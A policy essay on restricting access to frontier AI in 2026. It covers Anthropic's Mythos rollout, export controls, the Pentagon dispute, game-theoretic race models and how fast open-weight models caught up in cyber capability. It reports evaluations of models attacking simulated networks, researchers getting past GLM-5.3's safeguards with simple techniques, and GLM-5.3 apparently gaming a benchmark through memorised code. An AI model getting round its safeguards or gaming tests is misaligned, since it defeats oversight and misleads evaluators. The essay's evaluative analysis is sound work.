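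Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a criterion for the second group: a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. But the company declined to name the new members, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes, so outsiders could not check how it had applied the criterion. About 200 organisations had access to the Mythos model, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced security tools.

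Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. OpenAI similarly offered a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails to security researchers it had vetted. The two companies could therefore help decide which security firms had the best tools.

The government then took over part of that decision when the June export order led Anthropic to shut down both of its new models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Mythos 5 return on 26 June for companies and agencies on an approved list, while the public still had no access to Fable 5. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited release the same day. European officials and other allies complained that they now depended on decisions in Washington. Lutnick lifted the remaining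 controls on 30 June, but DW reports that he reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments, which included cooperating with the government on future models.

The legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes applying export controls to a model, and to remote access to it, as novel. The Commerce Department had previously told companies that using software over the internet was generally not an export. In August, five senators complained to the administration about an opaque, case-by-case process. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), they asked who made the decisions, how a company could challenge them, and what law allowed officials to seek changes to a model while raising the possibility of export controls.

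A few people have decided who gets access to Mythos, with little public explanation. That is one of the conditions for abuse, but there is no public evidence that any approved organisation used Mythos to attack anyone or that Anthropic used access to reward its friends. Access has widened. Security teams can now apply through a Cyber Verification Program and researchers through a Life Sciences Verification Program, and the price has fallen from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, although in April it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to run its larger security projects.

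### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits

The clearest case so far of a government putting pressure on a developer came after Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from a court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. Amodei refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk.

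Amodei (2026) explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointing out that some mass surveillance is already legal. The government can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would not prevent that. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current models too unreliable. He also said that the department had threatened to force the company to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry. Doing so would have come close to commandeering the model. The department eventually stopped using Claude and turned to other suppliers.

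OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that permits "all lawful purposes", subject to existing law and safety procedures. The agreement bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also kept some practical controls by running the models only in the cloud, operating its own safeguards and keeping its cleared staff involved. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data, the practice Amodei had singled out. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

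Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) objected that the government could later change the policies the contract relied on. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. Outsiders cannot check this because, as The Intercept (2026) reported, OpenAI and the government did not release the full contract. According to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News, Google later agreed to allow use for "any lawful government purpose", and Elon Musk's xAI also had a deal for classified work. By 1 May the Pentagon had cleared eight companies for its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026).

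The courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted lawfully. In August a federal judge in California found that it had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. In September an appeals court in Washington, considering a different legal rule, upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing work the contract allowed. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

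The dispute is mixed evidence for the concentration view. It confirms that a government will threaten a developer whose safety limits get in its way. But Anthropic's limits were themselves a safety restriction, and they restrained its most powerful customer. The Pentagon could get around them because it had other suppliers. Open-weight models would have made this even easier, since the Pentagon could have run one on its own machines, where no vendor could monitor it or cut it off. Making AI more widely available may therefore remove a check on a government that wants to surveil its own citizens.

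Supporters of the Pentagon think the company is the one with too much power. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, objects to a company keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces rely on. Voters did not choose Amodei, and a company that can veto some military uses today could insist on worse terms later. This is a serious objection, but it supports having Congress set the limits and does not show that unrestricted government use is safe.

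The public record covers everything up to the change of suppliers, but not how the Pentagon uses the new suppliers' models on classified networks.

### Oversight, open release and internal controls

Defenders of restriction reply that a few developers are easier to watch than thousands. An inspector can visit a handful of companies, and a court can order them to keep records. A government can make a company withdraw a closed model within hours, as the June order showed. Fewer developers may also race less, though that depends on how rivals respond to one another.

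The reply works only if the overseer is accountable and independent of the people with the power. In 2026 the US government was deciding who could use Anthropic's models while fighting the company in court over its refusal to loosen its terms. The power to withdraw dangerous models also lets officials threaten to withdraw safe ones. This is a good argument for published rules and a right of appeal, which the senators requested, but a weaker one for releasing the weights.

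Open release would also help the people whom supporters of the concentration view fear. A would-be dictator can download a model as easily as a human rights group can, and may have far more computing power to run it. Gomes cites figures that put about three quarters of the world's capacity in large AI clusters in the United States and about 15% in China. People with the same weights can therefore run very different numbers of copies. Open weights do more to spread power when a small defender can make good use of a single copy, for instance to find flaws in its own software, than when it faces an opponent that can run a million.

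A company can also restrain its own leaders by requiring several people to approve access to its strongest model, keeping logs that executives cannot alter, and letting outsiders test the model for hidden loyalties. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* compares such measures to the way some states divide their armed forces so that no single commander can seize power, on the condition that no one coalition can disable every means of recovery. If the same chief executive can dismiss the security team, edit the logs and end the outside testers' contract, the three controls amount to one. Anthropic keeps traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days and logs each time staff read it. That helps to catch dishonest customers and nosy employees, but it would not by itself stop the people who run the company.

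How much this counts against a restriction depends on how much the restriction raises the chance of a permanent seizure of power. In one example from the first section, a restriction reduced the harm from ordinary malicious use by 360 units a year. Suppose that a permanent seizure of power would do a million units of harm. The restriction would then do more harm than good if it raised the yearly chance of a seizure by more than 0.036 percentage points, or about one in 2,800. Nobody can estimate political risks that precisely. But open release also carries a risk of unlikely disasters, such as an engineered pandemic. If a pandemic would do as much harm as a seizure of power, an equally small increase in its probability would cancel the benefit of spreading power more widely.

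## The case that restraint still reduces harm

Most defenders of restraint concede that one developer cannot stop an AI race by dropping out. They argue that restraint can still make the race slower or less dangerous, and that rivals are more likely to hold back together than pessimists think.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues for restraint while conceding that one developer acting alone may achieve little. He distinguishes individual restraint, which a developer can exercise alone, from collective restraint, in which several developers slow down because of an agreement, a law or pressure on one another. A developer acting alone can "burn a lead", spending its head start on safety work and moving on before its rivals catch up, but the lead may give it very little time. It can also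 drop out and accept that it will fall behind, perhaps while still publishing safety research, but the companies still in the race then pose much the same danger as before.

A developer can hold back on its own without anyone else's agreement, and dropping out of the race gives nobody new power over the rest of the industry. But Carlsmith thinks a race calls for collective restraint. He considers this more likely within one country than between rival ones, though he is fairly pessimistic about both. A regulator can approve or refuse new models without building any, as aviation regulators do with planes, so companies can keep competing. Rival countries would find this harder to arrange. If an international body had to inspect an American model before approving it, the US government would expect the model's secrets to reach the Chinese government.

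### Does slowing down only help the reckless?

Grace wrote her 2022 essay partly to answer the claim that if "we" slow down AI, somebody worse will win. She asks who "we" are, and argues that if only fear of China stops the United States from restricting AI, then China could propose that both slow down and expect the Americans to agree. Somebody could point this out to people in China, she adds. She had recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia and found it much like dealing with American ones.

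She also doubts that coordination requires a world government. Almost nobody eats sand, even though no treaty forbids it, because people can see that it would be bad for them. If a powerful AI would probably destroy whoever built it, good information could largely replace a treaty. In response to the worry that calling for caution would antagonise AI researchers, she cites surveys in which the median researcher saw a 5–10% chance that AI would destroy humanity, so such a call takes the side of many researchers.

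She also complains that people treat any pressure that exists as overwhelming. They count a slowdown that cannot last forever as no slowdown at all, and they call a regulation worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects. This is a fair criticism of the cruder displacement argument that blocking anyone is pointless because some users will switch.

Grace also built a simple model of a race against a reckless rival. Each developer divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of its safety work also benefits the other. In one example, the rival puts everything into speed. If the careful developer does the same, it has a 50% chance of winning with an unsafe system. On Grace's figures, it should put everything into safety instead, even though it would then have no chance of winning, because the rival would win with a system halfway to full safety.

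She says the model is flawed in many ways, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that half of the safety work spreads. Anthropic justifies staying in the race by assuming nearly the opposite, that a developer who falls behind can no longer do useful safety research. One of the main points in dispute is therefore whether a company without a leading model can still produce research that the leaders will use.

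### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Grace gives an example of such a dilemma, an arms race in which a country loses 1 by building weapons and takes 10 from the other if it builds them alone. In each cell below, the first number is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| Arms race | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
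| A builds | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

A does better by building whether B holds back (9 instead of 0) or builds (−1 instead of −10), and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to build, meaning that this is the only pair of choices neither side would want to change alone. Yet both would prefer that neither built.

Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is an even chance of a disaster that costs each country 10. A country that builds alone gets 9 if all goes well and −11 if it doesn't, an average of −1. If both build, each gets an average of −6.

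| Race with a 50% chance of disaster | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

If B builds, A should still build. But if B holds back, A should hold back too, so there are two equilibria, one in which both build and one in which neither does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone.

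With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is below 45% and a stag hunt between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither country should build, whatever the other does. These thresholds depend on how bad the disaster is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, gives a general formula for the lower one. Let W be the value of winning, D the damage from a disaster and q its probability. If the rival holds back, building is worthwhile only when (1 − q)W is greater than qD, or when q is below W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

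The post was a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that mutual restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In Ash's view, a country that held back could not retaliate once its rival had a working superintelligence, so it would have lost. The reply was that the harm from losing doesn't affect what a country should do if it knows its rival is holding back.

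That is correct, but no country knows this for certain. In the second table, A should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that B will. If A lost 15 instead of 10 by holding back alone, it would need to be 90% sure. So Ash's worry makes cooperation harder even in a stag hunt, and the post accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

Carlsmith gives a similar example in probabilities. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing makes sense if the rival is rushing, but it adds 40 percentage points of risk if the rival is holding back. He thinks assuming the worst can bring it about, because a country that expects its rival to rush will rush too. He also warns that the real situation could be worse than either game, because a leader who doesn't believe in the danger may press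 ahead whatever anyone else does, and may not even want a mutual slowdown. Trump sounded much like such a leader in September 2026, and less so by November.

This argument assumes a disaster that also ruins the AI's developer, and much malicious use would not do that. When criminals use a model for fraud or ransomware, most of the damage falls on people who had no say in releasing it, while the developer keeps its revenue. For these harms, the first table describes competing companies better, and they may need a law or the threat of lawsuits before they hold back. The second table fits an engineered pandemic better, because a pandemic would harm the developer too.

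### The matrix in "Against racing to AGI"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work. Supporters of racing to build it believe that the first country to control it could dominate all the others. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) models that belief as a prisoner's dilemma, then changes one payoff at a time until the game becomes a stag hunt.

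| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation makes mutual restraint more valuable | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change reflects dangers such as misuse of AGI, a preventive war and a loss of human control. The second reflects doubts about how much the winner would gain. A country that is only slightly ahead may be unable to dominate the others, and rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. For the last change, they argue that countries which cooperate can also share safety research, work together against misuse and check that the others are keeping their promises. The last row again has two equilibria. Each country gets 5 if both hold back and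 1 if both race.

The argument depends heavily on that last change. After the first, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. After the second, a country gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races, so a cautious government would race. Only the gain from cooperation makes holding back strictly better, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't estimate the likelihood of enough cooperation, though they point out that rivals cooperated during the Cold War.

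They also acknowledge that their payoffs only rank the outcomes and don't measure how much better or worse each one is. They take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, so their numbers may understate the argument against racing. If racing together were worse than losing, holding back would be the best choice whatever the rival did. They are unsure about deterrence, in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects. It could buy time, but it could also lead to missile strikes on data centres and perhaps nuclear war.

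### What safety rules cost

Many restrictions are far milder than a pause. Grace was answering Scott Alexander's reasons against slowing down, and he has since argued that the safety rules under discussion would hardly slow the United States at all. He made this estimate in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a December 2025 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The rules he discussed, such as California's SB 53, call for the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make a biological weapon.

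Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already run tests of this kind, and he estimated their budgets at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that he expected GPT-6 to cost to train. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would raise the cost about tenfold, to 1% of the cost of training. He added perhaps another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and devices that report where chips are.

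By his count, the United States had ten times China's computing power, and a 2% loss would reduce that to about 9.8 times. He equated the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, the rules would shorten it by three to six days.

Alexander thinks chip exports matter far more. In the projections he cites for 2026, the United States adds 31 times as much new computing power as China if nobody smuggles chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continues, and only about twice as much if Washington allows sales of advanced chips to China. He also suspects that safety rules could help the United States stay ahead. Better security would make models harder to steal, tracking chips would hinder smugglers, and modest rules now might prevent a disaster that would lead to much harsher rules.

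His estimate of the American lead now looks too high. The figures Gomes cites imply an advantage of about five to one, and the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are months behind the leading models. Even so, a few days would make little difference.

In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the blogger Rohit Krishnan disputed the figure of a few per cent. He argued that compliance burdens a company mainly by slowing everybody else down. He estimated that Facebook's legal department had about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but thought it slowed the business by much more than that. He conceded that Facebook presumably finds this worthwhile. He also expected rules to grow once there was a bureaucracy to enforce them, and he doubted that China would remain content to follow the leaders.

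Alexander answered that he had already multiplied the direct cost by ten to cover such friction. Krishnan accepted 1–2% as a reasonable insider's estimate of the cost, but replied that friction, unlike a tax, limits how fast an organisation can move. For example, if rules made every stage of development take 10% longer, a company would be more than nine weeks behind schedule after two years.

Neither of them has measured the effect, and it probably varies from rule to rule. Publishing a safety policy takes little time, but waiting for laboratory studies before each release could cause long delays. Anthropic found that more powerful models were available before its own studies had produced results. Alexander's figures support rules that cause little delay, but they don't show that a country could pause alone without losing its lead. He notes that most people who want a pause want a mutual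 one.

### What delay buys

If a capability reaches defenders some months before it reaches attackers, the defenders can use those months to fix weaknesses. Suppose a new model can find the flaws in a hospital's software, and the supplier needs five months to find and patch them with the model's help. If attackers get the model on the same day, they have up to five months to exploit the flaws. If they get an equivalent model two months later, they have up to three months, and if they get it six months later, the supplier has already patched the flaws it found. The benefit depends on how long the delay lasts and on whether the supplier has access to the model and uses it.

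A pause in development withholds better AI from both attackers and defenders, so defenders gain only time for work they can do without it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think much of the necessary work is of this kind. Keeping dangerous systems away from people who would misuse them requires laws and institutions, which better AI does little to speed up. A race to develop AI also encourages companies to keep secrets, which makes it harder for the public to debate what they are doing.

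Grace points out that a year's delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and people need to use only a tiny part of that time well. Politics can also change quickly, as when people changed their minds about Covid in February 2020, and a year's delay may win support for a longer one. She admits that the best time to delay is uncertain. If safety research is more productive when dangerous systems are close, a developer that can delay only briefly might do better to wait until then.

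Carlsmith points out that while superintelligence is delayed, people die whom a safe one might have saved, and other catastrophes remain possible. He puts an individual's chance of death at 0.75% a year and the chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes at 0.1%. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily reduce the risk enough to justify a few years of delay, though perhaps not decades. But the other risks might grow during a pause if existing models spread dangerous biological knowledge faster than defences improve. That is a reason to pause early, if at all, which conflicts with the advice to save the delay for later.

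Carlsmith doubts that even a collective pause could last for decades. He cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, an outlaw project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Inspectors can look for large data centres, but to be confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms, governments would need surveillance that he finds much more frightening than monitoring chips.

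This brings him close to the concentration view. His greatest worry about international restraint is that it could put AI development under one project or one dominant country, and he also fears that democracies might give up their lead to authoritarian governments. He still thinks a large group of countries could enforce limits on computing power for at least a few years, and he expects those years to be the most valuable for safety research.

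## How soon others build what one developer withholds

Withholding a capability helps only until someone else offers it. In the best-known cases, other developers took between a few weeks and two years to catch up.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI set the precedent for withholding a model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version. It feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

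In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published their own full-size version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that plenty of other people could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced his own replica in June but decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI and others. He had come to think that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that developers should have a habit of caution before then.

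In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, only through an online service with a waiting list. The next month, Connor Leahy and others founded EleutherAI to build an open equivalent, partly because they wanted safety researchers outside the big companies to be able to examine a large model. EleutherAI's largest model, released in February 2022, had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Meta matched GPT-3's size in May 2022, nearly two years after OpenAI, and gave the full model to researchers who applied. Meta said that restricted access had held back work on problems such as bias and toxic language. In July 2022 an international collaboration called BigScience published BLOOM, a model of similar size that anyone could download.

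The teams that built these replicas said closed access was part of their reason for doing so. Other companies, including DeepMind and AI21 Labs, built models at least as large in the same period without trying to widen access.

### Rival models after Mythos Preview

The wait was much shorter in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, which require breaking into a system and retrieving hidden text. No model could solve any tasks of that difficulty before April 2025.

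AISI also tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview started with access to the network, which nobody was defending, so AISI concluded only that it could attack small and weakly defended systems.

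OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and it also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Some people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated, but the first tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

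Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The index puts the later version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. The estimate for Mythos Preview is highly uncertain, with a 90% range of three to 13 months.

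The size of the lead also depended on the skill tested. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared both models in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known browser flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. On a set of difficult capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, 71% to 66%.

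Anthropic may have had little to withhold when it came to finding flaws. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, which is heavily checked software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the AI tools that had already searched the code. Other partners were more impressed, and recorded vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations rose sharply in April and May. But Anthropic had also offered partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding.

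### How far behind open-weight models are

GPT-5.5 runs on OpenAI's servers, with safeguards. Someone who wants similar abilities without supervision has to wait for an open-weight model.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates how long open-weight models take to match closed models at hacking. AISI gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested it on simulated networks. It then looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had earlier found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between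 January and September 2025.

AISI trusts the network results less, because it has only a few networks and cannot always tell why a model gets stuck. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. These models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

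CAISI tested GLM-5.2 independently and also found its hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. Its overall capability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2.

Epoch AI measures general capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and measured how far back one would have to go to find a leading model that was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025. These figures use a lenient standard. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be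 six months.

Epoch AI returned to the subject of hacking in October. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier.

### When open-weight models reached the level of Mythos

The July estimates compared GLM-5.2 with models older than Mythos Preview, so they could not show how long open-weight developers would take to match Mythos. Three later models provide better evidence of that delay.

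The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 finished The Last Ones, a multi-step cyber test, once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best models did so in about 20.

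Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model capable enough to justify holding back its weights for two weeks while the company strengthened its safeguards. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. However, Epoch AI had already warned that the leading models were close to the highest score CyberGym allows, which makes it a poor way to tell them apart.

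In late September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". The researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and has a reason to stress the model's danger, but it was also admitting that the head start it had given defenders was over.

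Even so, GLM-5.3 probably did not match Mythos Preview. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the security company Irregular's 13 realistic attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Its success rate was at most 23%, which would require every attempt at those three scenarios to have succeeded. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs on the same benchmark, so it was more reliable if the scenarios were the same.

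An attacker may not need a model as good as Mythos. Once programmers publish a security fix, anyone can study it to work out what was wrong before users receive it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, closed most of the remaining gap, even though the company had removed cyberattack material from its training data. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Anthropic released Mythos 5, a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, in June, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

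A rival closed model came close to Mythos Preview about two weeks after Anthropic's April announcement. An open-weight model showed the same kind of skill just under five months after the announcement, and another reached at least a similar level on AISI's networks after about seven months.

### Why the estimates differ

| Evaluator | Date of estimate | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
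| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter standard |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General capability | 6 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | About 5 months |

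Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind on hacking than on other tasks, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The evaluators used different tests and defined catching up differently. They also measured at different times, which matters a great deal when the leading models have just improved sharply.

Suppose the best closed model's score rises by two points a month until it reaches 100 on 1 April, then jumps to 114 the same day with the release of a new model. Open-weight models also gain two points a month, four months behind the old trend, so they reach 100 on 1 August with a measured lag of four months. On 1 October they reach 104, which the closed models passed on 1 April, so the lag is now six months. They reach 114 the following March, eleven months after the closed model. The measured lag has nearly tripled, even though open-weight models improved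 at the same rate throughout.

Something like this may explain why Epoch AI's estimate for hacking in October was at the top of AISI's range from July. The example also suggests that open-weight developers sped up. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's index, so a developer that consistently trailed by four months would have needed about eleven months to match it. Moonshot took about seven months to reach the level of Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's index and AISI's networks are different tests.

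The true lag could be longer than the published figures for two reasons. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes the excitement in June when GLM-5.2 seemed to match Opus 4.8 at working independently on long tasks. CAISI then ran its own software test, which developers could not have trained on, and GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Second, models can score higher by remembering code they have already seen. When Irregular tested GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws planted in open-source code, it found that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, though Irregular had seen closed models rely on memorised code too.

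The other problem is that outsiders can't test a company's unreleased models. Epoch AI points out that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, and its index includes only models with enough public results. If a company finishes a model in January and announces it in April, and an open-weight rival matches it in November, the public record shows a seven-month lag, although the company was ahead for ten months. (Open-weight developers also test models before release, so the error is the difference between the two delays.) The hidden months matter most to people who worry about concentration, because only insiders can use the model during that time. For criminals who plan to download a model, the date the weights are released matters more.

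### How much time withholding bought

None of these lags exactly measures the time Anthropic gained by restricting Mythos Preview, because Anthropic keeps its models' weights closed anyway. If it had released Mythos Preview to the public in April, it would have sold access through its own service, as it did with Fable 5 two months later. Criminals who needed weights they could download would still have had to wait for a Chinese model. Most of the five to seven months therefore came from keeping the weights closed.

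The restricted release gave extra protection against people who would have bypassed the safeguards on a public version. This protection lasted about two months, until Fable 5 came out with its classifiers, and less for anything GPT-5.5 could do equally well. Two months may still have helped Anthropic's partners a lot in their search for flaws. By September they had found more than 10,000 in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, though that figure doesn't show how many were fixed.

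### Whether withholding caused the rivals' work

Competitors may catch up quickly because they copied the leader or were already working toward the same thing, so a short lag doesn't prove that restraint provokes competitors, though critics sometimes treat it as proof. In the formula from the first section, G includes only harm from what competitors built *because* a developer held back.

GPT-5.5 can't have been a response to the restrictions on Mythos Preview, because a company does not plan, train and test a model like that in 16 days. OpenAI was already working on it, and models' hacking skills were improving quickly across the industry. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that faster trend.

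The Chinese models are harder to judge, because American officials say that their developers copied American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot, K3's developer, of distilling Anthropic's models. The article suggests that K3's poor results on hacking support the accusation. A White House memorandum in April had said that distilled models look good on selected benchmarks without matching the original's full performance. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example.

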